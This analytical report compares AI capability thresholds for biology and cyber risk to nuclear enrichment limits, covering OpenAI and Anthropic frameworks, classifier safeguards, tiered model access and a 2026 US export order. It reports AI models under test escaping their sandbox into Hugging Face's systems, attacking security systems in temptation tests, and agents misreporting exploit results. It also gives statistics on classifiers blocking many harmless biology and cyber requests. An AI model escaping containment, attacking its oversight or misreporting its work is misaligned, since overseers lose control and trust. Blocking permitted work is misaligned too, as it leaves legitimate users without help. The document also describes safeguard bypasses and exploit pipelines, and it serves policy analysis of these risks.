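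Anthropic blocked advanced biology research in Fable 5 and offered it to vetted users through Mythos 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that, for other users, a "sometimes comically" broad range of biological questions makes the service switch to an older model.

The distinction between novices and experts is more useful, though it applies to people rather than models. Few novices have a legitimate need for help with the whole path to a known weapon, even if many need help with single steps. The experts who need novel designs mostly work in industry or at universities, so a developer can check their identity and purpose. A developer could refuse novices a fairly narrow class of requests and give experts more help, which is roughly what both companies do.

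According to CSIS, a single threshold of ability is hard to set because attackers start with different resources and skills. CSIS compares these to the rungs of a ladder, and the point where an attack becomes feasible to a gate. A model adds some rungs, but a state laboratory starts much nearer the gate than a student does. The remaining effort therefore varies between attackers, as it does with uranium, but there is no unit like the SWU to express it.

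For a novice, much of that effort happens outside the model, in obtaining materials and doing skilled work by hand. Governments can try to preserve these obstacles directly, for example by having companies that sell custom DNA screen their customers and the sequences they request. The US health department issued a screening framework in 2023, but CSIS notes that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

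### Biological design models

Some models are trained on DNA or protein sequences rather than text, and they propose new sequences. In a study published in August 2026, researchers used such models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. CSIS stresses how much expert labour this took, including further training of the models, filtering of the candidates and extensive laboratory screening.

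Thresholds based on how much a model helps novices are a poor fit for these models, because a novice could do little with the output. The concern is how much they help a laboratory that already has the skills, which is closer to what CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical level cover.

The revoked US executive order set a separate threshold for specialised design models, but the separation is becoming harder to maintain. On the virus-shell task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the later Claude models that Anthropic tested, all of them general-purpose, did better than a simple use of ESM-2, a specialised protein model. A limit that covered only specialised design models would therefore miss some of the ability it was meant to control.

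## Cyber capability thresholds

A model's cyber abilities are easier to test than its biological ones. Most trials of biological uplift stop at written plans, but a tester can let a model attack a real program on an isolated computer and see whether it gets in. Computer security is therefore a good place to look for an AI equivalent of uranium's enrichment percentage, if one exists.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to prevent, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's makers don't yet know about, so they have had no chance to fix it.

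### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI uses the same level names for cyber as for biology, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can develop working zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when told only the goal.

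The High and Critical levels differ in degree. In December 2025, OpenAI explained High as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to help meaningfully with complex, stealthy intrusions. On that reading, a High model can already do some of what the Critical definition describes, and the remaining differences are how many systems it can break and how much human help it needs. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that because High requires "automating", a model might make human hackers far more productive and still not qualify. It also calls the Critical threshold extremely high.

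Even so, OpenAI reached Critical about seven months after it first treated a model as High, which it did with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, was also High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. The company released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November the company also rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, while its predecessor had been High.

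The published evidence for Astra's rating includes expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control. This is strong evidence of ability, but two systems are not obviously "many". OpenAI also paraphrases "without human intervention" as without a person "guiding each step", which is easier to meet. The loose wording led to the more cautious rating here, but a company in a hurry to release a model could use the same wording to justify a less cautious one.

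Other developers have drawn the line differently. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set a threshold at significant help with high-impact attacks that cuts their cost by a factor of ten or more. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from the same month, described a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2025 set no formal threshold for cyber operations but listed them as an ability to investigate, and suggested tiered access as a possible response. Anthropic did roughly that with Claude Mythos Preview a year later. Only Google DeepMind's version contains a number, which someone could in principle check.

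### What the tests measure

The simplest tests are single exercises such as capture-the-flag, in which testers hide text in a deliberately flawed system and the model passes if it breaks in and reads it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on such a test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

Scores like these soon reach the maximum. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to write exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days. On another test, ExploitGym, a version of Astra called GPT-6 Cyber scored only 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor,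 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A regulator who wanted to define Critical by a percentage would therefore have to specify the test and replace it every few months.

Testers can also time how long human specialists take to complete many tasks, then report the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, such as 50%. Unlike a percentage score, this measure has no maximum, but testers must keep adding longer tasks. It is less informative about danger when a task is long only because it is tedious.

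Tests on simulated networks come closest to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs one in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and in May a newer version finished it in six of ten.

Each version of Mythos Preview had only ten attempts, so the improvement from April to May is plausible but not well established. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. Tests on a simulated network also don't measure how a model would fare against staff who are watching for intruders, unless the testers include such staff.

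### A jump or a curve

A small improvement can look large when an attack has many steps. Finishing the 32-step attack looks like a threshold because Opus 4.6 got halfway on average and the next model could take over the network. If every step succeeds with the same probability q and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of finishing is q^32 and the average number of steps completed is q + q^2 + … + q^32.

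| Result on the 32-step attack | Success rate needed at each step |
|---|---|
| 16 steps on average | 95.3% |
| Finishing 3 attempts in 10 | 96.3% |
| Finishing 6 attempts in 10 | 98.4% |

On these assumptions, the failure rate per step falls from 4.7% to 3.7% to 1.6%. But real steps are not equally hard. If Opus 4.6 usually got stuck at the same two or three steps, Mythos Preview may have gained a skill that its predecessor lacked, which the average would hide. Results for each step would help show whether this happened.

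The largest recorded jump is in writing exploits. In an Anthropic experiment, Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment and got partway in 29 more. Anthropic had written a month before publishing this result that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

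Even a jump that large differs from the physical threshold in uranium. A bomb-maker gains nothing from using more uranium below about 6% enrichment, but an attacker can still gain a lot by adding effort when a model doesn't finish an attack alone. A person can do the step that the model keeps failing, or the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts give an 83% chance that at least one works, provided the failures don't alert the target.

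A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks probably increases continuously, though steeply in places. Who can use that ability changes more abruptly. A model that completes half an attack is useful mainly to people who can do the rest themselves. Once a model can sometimes complete the whole attack, people without that skill can use it too. This is a good reason to pay attention to the first complete run, even if it doesn't correspond to a distinct change in the model's weights.

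### One flaw, two uses

A line for AI must also permit most civilian work, which is the harder requirement to meet for security work. OpenAI's October 2026 search for flaws in Linux illustrates the difficulty. Linux runs Android phones, cloud services and supercomputers, and its kernel, the core of the system, has more than 40 million lines of code.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the procedure. One group of AI agents picked out the roughly 7% of the Linux code that an ordinary user can reach and that matters for security. A second group read it and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Others tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724. Further agents tested the most promising of these and produced working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, each of which would give an ordinary user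 full control of the machine. The system also wrote a patch for each flaw, and human researchers reviewed the results before anything went to Linux's maintainers.

An attacker would want almost all of this. Attackers and defenders both have to choose where to look, find a possible flaw, show that it is real and work out how much damage it could do. The defender then writes a fix, checks that it breaks nothing else, persuades the maintainers to accept it and waits for users to install it. The attacker instead keeps the flaw secret and makes the exploit reliable, but still needs a target and a way in, because these flaws only help someone who already has an account on the machine.

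Developers could try to draw the line just before exploitation by offering the public a model that finds and repairs flaws but can't exploit them. Opus 4.6 was close to such a model for a time. Defenders would lose something, but perhaps not much. They could patch all 1,724 confirmed flaws without writing exploits, but they would know less about which to fix first, which matters when maintainers are short of time. Medical isotope producers accepted a similar drawback when they gave up highly enriched uranium.

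An attacker who has a confirmed, unpatched flaw has already done much of the work of building an exploit, and can finish it by hand or with another model. Published patches also help attackers, because they show where the flaw was. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects that, within a few years, even less capable models may be able to develop exploits for disclosed flaws. A model kept just short of writing exploits would therefore leave attackers with less work than the label "reactor-grade" suggests.

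Finding flaws doesn't always take a frontier model either. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* reports that Hadrian, a Dutch security company, found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours by giving ordinary models a well-organised procedure. Hadrian was promoting its own tool, and these applications were probably easier targets than the Linux kernel. But the result suggests that a threshold based on the model alone will miss part of the ability to find flaws.

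### The price of an exploit

In security, unlike in biology, the remaining effort can be measured in dollars. OpenAI's October run cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 exploits. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, GPT-5.6 Sol had produced 166 in July for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The October run therefore produced 5.7 times as many exploits for 2.4 times as much money. Hacking contests have paid between $20,000 and $70,000 for an exploit of this kind.

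Dollars per exploit is a rough counterpart of the separative work unit, and Google DeepMind's factor of ten would require a quantity of this kind. The price fell by almost 60% in the roughly three months between the July and October runs. Those runs may have differed in more than the model, and the price also depends on the software. OpenAI paid about $1,570 per exploit on a version of Linux that Google had hardened. Even so, such a rapid fall makes it unlikely that a danger threshold set in dollars would stay valid.

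OpenAI produced these figures itself, and International Business Times notes that outsiders have done little to verify its results for GPT-6 Cyber. Agents also misreport their own work. In an early run they claimed 200 exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of those had succeeded through a different flaw from the one assigned. Still, Linux maintainers have accepted repairs for some of the flaws, which would be unlikely if most of the findings were false.

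### What early access gave defenders

Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave vetted organisations access to the model for defensive work. The clearest published result of early access comes from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* reports that, by Mozilla's count in April 2026, the model had helped the company find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. Techzine remarked on the lack of false positives, which have long made automated searches a nuisance to maintainers.

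The Firefox vulnerabilities used in Anthropic's exploit experiment show how defenders benefit from a head start. Opus 4.6 found them when it could rarely exploit them, and Mozilla fixed them all in the next version of Firefox. By the time Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn them into 181 exploits, anyone who had updated the browser was safe from them.

However, one round of repairs doesn't remove every vulnerability. OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber to find another 81 unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Some may have entered the code after April, but the stronger model probably also found old flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. Each new model may uncover more vulnerabilities for defenders to fix and attackers to exploit.

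Early access also moves the bottleneck from finding flaws to dealing with them. InfoQ (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, had several hundred Linux crashes he hadn't had time to check, and was holding them back to avoid burdening the maintainers with false alarms. In its Patch the Planet programme, OpenAI relies on engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits to reproduce findings, remove duplicates and reassess severity before anyone contacts a maintainer.

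Ten days into OpenAI's October work on Linux, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws and were preparing repairs for 43 more, and another 299 were under public discussion. More than half had not reached any of these stages. Only 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so OpenAI can't take credit for every repair. The maintainers may be catching up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, as writing in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". The article also cites Google's finding that monthly vulnerability disclosures have more than doubled since the start of 2026, and that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit has risen similarly.

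### A threshold as a trigger for duties

OpenAI's cyber levels trigger requirements for safeguards, and a company can safeguard a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders, so the levels don't depend on separating good uses from bad. The requirements are largely the same as those for biology, including the halt at Critical. At High, OpenAI must also guard against a cyber model acting on its own before using it internally on a large scale.

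The duties had some effect. In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and delayed parts of its release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. According to Constantin, the new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. OpenAI was also responding to a security breach that summer, so the threshold doesn't explain all of these steps. The halt was also short, as OpenAI released the model 27 days after saying it "cannot rule out" Critical.

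OpenAI also judges its own compliance, and it began rewriting the framework just as its models reached the top level. There may be good reasons for the rewrite, since Axios notes that most of the document dates from 2023, when nobody had a model like Astra. But it shows the same weakness as Anthropic's late change to its biological threshold, which is that the company bound by the rules can also change them.

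A breach in July 2026 is a more serious problem for the claim that thresholds protect people. OpenAI models that were taking a cyber test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that testers had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. OpenAI believes that the full safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Astra, the first model that OpenAI would rate Critical, was not involved. Measuring a model's cyber ability means letting it attack something, so the test itself can cause harm, whereas an inspector can weigh uranium without any risk of setting off a bomb.

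After the breach, OpenAI built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, rated Critical, never did. These are OpenAI's own simulations, and Astra may behave differently elsewhere. But if the result is even roughly right, capability thresholds correctly rank the two models by what a criminal could do with them, but not by what they might do unprompted.

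The case for a threshold against criminals is fairly good, mostly because a developer that recognises a new level of ability before release can give defenders a head start of some weeks or months. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" and admits that it may be temporary. How much defenders gain depends on who can use the model. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, joined OpenAI's programme for defenders by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He had GPT-5.6 Sol examine some code in which he had found a flaw years before, and within two hours it found a severe vulnerability affecting Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it, but an attacker with a driving licence could have gained the same access and made the same request.

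## One model offered in a safeguarded and a less restricted version

When the same request can come from a defender or an attacker, a developer can give different customers different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released a single model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which came with safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of them, went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, mainly the partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic charged the same price for both, so vetting was the only added barrier to getting Mythos 5.

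Mythos 5 has different safeguards for different users. Glasswing partners got the model without its cyber safeguards. A programme planned for biologists would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, so a vetted virologist would still get no help with exploits.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to fix a bug in a payroll program. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems running alongside the model, check the request and the answer for content about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for signs that a competitor is distilling the model. The payroll bug should trigger none of them, so Fable 5 answers with its full ability.

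If a classifier detects one of these subjects, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the service tells the customer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 is too weak to complete the high-risk requests. Businesses that connect their own software to the model must set up this switch themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a hand-over. That is an average over all customers, and the rate for any one profession could differ widely from it. At launch, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a microbiologist would have triggered the classifiers routinely, while an accountant might never trigger one.

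Anthropic also trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it examines past traffic for patterns of misuse. To do this, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The records help it find attacks spread over many requests that each look harmless on their own. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data and to log each time an employee looks at it.

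The classifiers did well in tests. When nobody tried to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. It also complied with none of the single harmful requests sent by an outside partner, some of which used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards). In over 1,000 hours, outside testers found no universal jailbreak, the most serious kind, which unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

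However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. This matters more than the perfect score on single requests, because a real attacker would keep trying. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and costly to develop that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

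### Which cyber work Fable 5 allowed

In early July, after a US export order had forced it to suspend both models for part of June, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block |
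| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying captured malware | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Anthropic prohibits work that helps attackers far more than defenders, though it concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques. Security professionals also routinely do high-risk dual-use work. Its legitimacy depends on who is doing it and who authorized it, and a classifier can't reliably determine either from the text of a request. Vetting customers helps most with this kind of work, and Anthropic planned to block such requests in Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

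Fable 5 was allowed to look for a vulnerability if other widely available models could find it too, so a competitor's release could make a blocked task allowed. In September, Anthropic moved the boundary to just before exploitation by letting the next version, Fable 5.1, search for vulnerabilities generally. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the classifiers still redirected penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs.

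### The cost of caution

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and says Fable 5 had a much larger one than any earlier model.

The safeguards mostly affect honest customers, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose that one cyber request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 990 malicious ones and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, but any classifier that looks for rare misuse has this problem.

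pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash from AI researchers once they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. Within days of the launch, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* cited customers' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as evidence that they were strong. Blocking harmless requests is weak evidence of strength, because a classifier can do so and still be easy to evade.

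Benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance on general work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and the safeguarded Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks in which the safeguards intervene. For most customers, the safeguarded version is nearly as good as the less restricted one.

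Fable 5's classifiers affected biology most, blocking almost every biology question at launch. Anthropic would otherwise have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. To fix this, staff took advice from experts inside and outside the company, rewrote the rules that define blocked content and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses. They then used the rules to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

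Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the new classifier reduced biology hand-overs by about 85% in the company's tests. Customers could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework. In September, Anthropic made a narrower claim, applying the 85% only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development. Captopril, Anthropic's own example, shows why that is hard to fix, because scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

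Anthropic tightened its cyber safeguards before loosening them. A new classifier at the end of June flagged more harmless coding work. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to bring about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further fall of about 60% in cyber blocks and 40% in biology blocks for Fable 5.2, released in November.

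If the two cyber reductions multiply, Fable 5.2 blocks about 16% as many cyber requests as Fable 5 did after June. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the reductions across different products. Some of the drop came from permitting more work, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifiers got better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic says the safeguards in Fable 5.2 are as robust as those in 5.1. An outsider would want to see how many harmful requests get through each version and how many harmless ones are blocked.

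*Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls the policy of keeping data for 30 days "onerous", and Anthropic admitted that the policy hurt its relations with customers. Anthropic has since designed a system in which business customers store the records on their own cloud servers and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention. These customers are probably low-risk, but if someone took over one of their accounts, Anthropic would find it harder to reconstruct the attack.

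### How OpenAI divides access to Astra

OpenAI also restricts what its public flagship can do, but it gives vetted users something stronger in more than one way. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI launched the model with defensive tasks such as secure code review allowed and exploit creation blocked. Vetted participants in OpenAI's Daybreak programme received Astra first. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* adds that the delay frustrated other users and that Altman apologised.

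OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders access to general-purpose models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Daybreak Red is for authorised penetration testing and exploit development. OpenAI judges applications on the applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users can then flip a switch in OpenAI's Codex programming app to reduce refusals for a request.

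Some Red customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI trained for vulnerability research. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. So OpenAI's strongest cyber model differs from its public one in ability as well as safeguards, whereas Fable and Mythos differ only in safeguards. Theft of Astra would still be dangerous, since OpenAI rates both models Critical. In biology, OpenAI has used Anthropic's approach, with GPT-Rosalind-6 as the less restricted version of Astra.

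OpenAI restricts how approved customers use GPT-6 Cyber, as well as who can become one. International Business Times reports that requests from customers' own software must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. OpenAI also limits requests that could severely damage essential services.

Cyber defenders have also complained about restrictions on AI models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) found that many of them faced high refusal rates across frontier models. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. This is a good argument for letting defenders do anything the open-weight models can already do, but a weaker one for abilities that only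 the restricted models have, because those attackers lack them too.

### Measuring how badly a safeguard has failed

Companies and governments have had no agreed way to tell each other how serious a jailbreak is. Along with its categories of cyber work, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

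Assessors score four factors:

| Factor | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak speeds up even experts | Existing tools can do the same, or the output is unreliable |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The model does most of the work | The attacker needs great skill with language models |
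| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or the finder keeps it confidential |

The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Assessors may raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as an example of the highest level, CJS-4, and help with a simple database attack from common tutorials as an example of the lowest, CJS-0.

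The rating depends on the date as well as on what the model does. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Uranium enriched to 60% stays at 60% no matter how many people have it. A moving baseline is useful for deciding which failure to repair first, but it is a poor basis for a lasting limit.

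Discoverability is also hard for a developer to judge. If only one trustworthy researcher knows a technique, a low score is correct. But a hostile government that had found the same technique would also keep it secret, so the assessors would have no way to know their score was too low.

Even so, the scale covers something the capability thresholds leave out, which is how much work an ordinary customer would still have to do to get the dangerous ability from a safeguarded model. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability are both rough measures of that work, although nobody has defined units for them.

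### What the line separates

Reactor fuel and bomb material differ in composition, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so an inspector who compared those weights would find no difference. The line between the two models depends on who is using them and what they request, and checking it means examining Anthropic's classifiers, customer list and records.

A closer nuclear counterpart would be a power station that ran on highly enriched uranium and sold only electricity. Its customers would benefit from the fuel without holding it, and everyone else would depend on the station's guards to prevent theft. Denatured fuel, by contrast, offers some protection even after a theft, because the thief still needs a separation plant to make weapons material from it.

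Anyone who stole the weights of Fable 5 would also have Mythos 5, because the classifiers are separate systems and the thief could run the model without them. Only the refusals Anthropic trained into the model would remain, and fine-tuning can remove those cheaply, as Klyman and Piliero point out. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, but would have little else to do.

A developer of open-weight models cannot use this arrangement, because publishing the weights would give the same ability to everyone who could run them. The arrangement also makes the security of the weights matter more than it would if the public version were a less capable model. Fable 5 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from Anthropic, so Anthropic and its partners probably have more computers to protect.

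A competitor could obtain some of the ability through distillation, without stealing anything. Anthropic describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts for this. The competitor would learn little about exploits directly from Fable 5, since a weaker model answers those questions, but it could still acquire programming skills useful for writing exploits.

The weaker model also has to stay weak enough. In November, Anthropic was still sending cyber requests to Opus 4.8, even though newer Opus models were available. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A model from a lower tier had therefore outperformed a recent restricted model on this test, and Anthropic now vets security teams that want Opus 5.5's advanced cyber abilities as well.

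### Export-grade encryption and civilian GPS

The United States has offered weakened civilian versions of sensitive technologies before. In the 1990s, its export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. American companies could generally sell abroad only products with short keys, often 40 bits long, while customers at home could buy products with 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an attacker with many computers to try them all. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, did this in about eight days to read a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's software.

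The export rules cost American companies sales but could not keep strong encryption from foreigners, because the methods were public and programmers abroad could write their own software. In January 2000, the government allowed exports of most retail encryption products, whatever their key length, after a review. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that an attacker could force a connection to use them.

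Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites transmitted signals for both civilian and military users. From 1990, the US government deliberately added errors to the civilian signal, which left it accurate to about 100 metres. Military receivers with the right cryptographic keys could remove the errors. Civilians got round them by using a receiver at a known location to work out the current error and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces had too few military receivers and used civilian ones, so the government temporarily stopped adding the errors.

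President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved roughly tenfold overnight. His government explained that it could now deny the signal in a particular region if security required it. In 2007, the government decided to buy a next generation of satellites that could not add the errors.

GPS is the closer match for Fable 5, because the operator kept control of the satellites and decided what each class of user received. Export-grade software was in the buyer's hands, with the weakness built in. But both policies reduced a quality that ordinary customers wanted, secrecy in the software and accuracy in GPS. Fable 5's blocks don't affect most customers' work, so fewer of them have a reason to demand the full version. Security researchers and biologists do have a reason, and Anthropic has already narrowed the blocks several times in five months. It would face stronger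 pressure if a rival released the weights of a model as capable as Mythos 5. Fable's blocks would then protect about as little as the 40-bit export limit did once foreign programmers were writing their own strong encryption.

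## The US export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export law to them, much as it once had to strong encryption. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials had to decide who could use which model without an agreed measurement.

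### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. It had tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand, and a person close to the company claimed that officials had approved the release, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

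On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

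Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use the model too, as could Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained blocked until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after Fable 5 had been unavailable for almost 19 days. It had been on the market for about three days before that.

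### How a letter can control a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export rules for civilian technology with military uses. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, with technical descriptions that let any company check whether its product is covered. But it can also send a single company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public consultation. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

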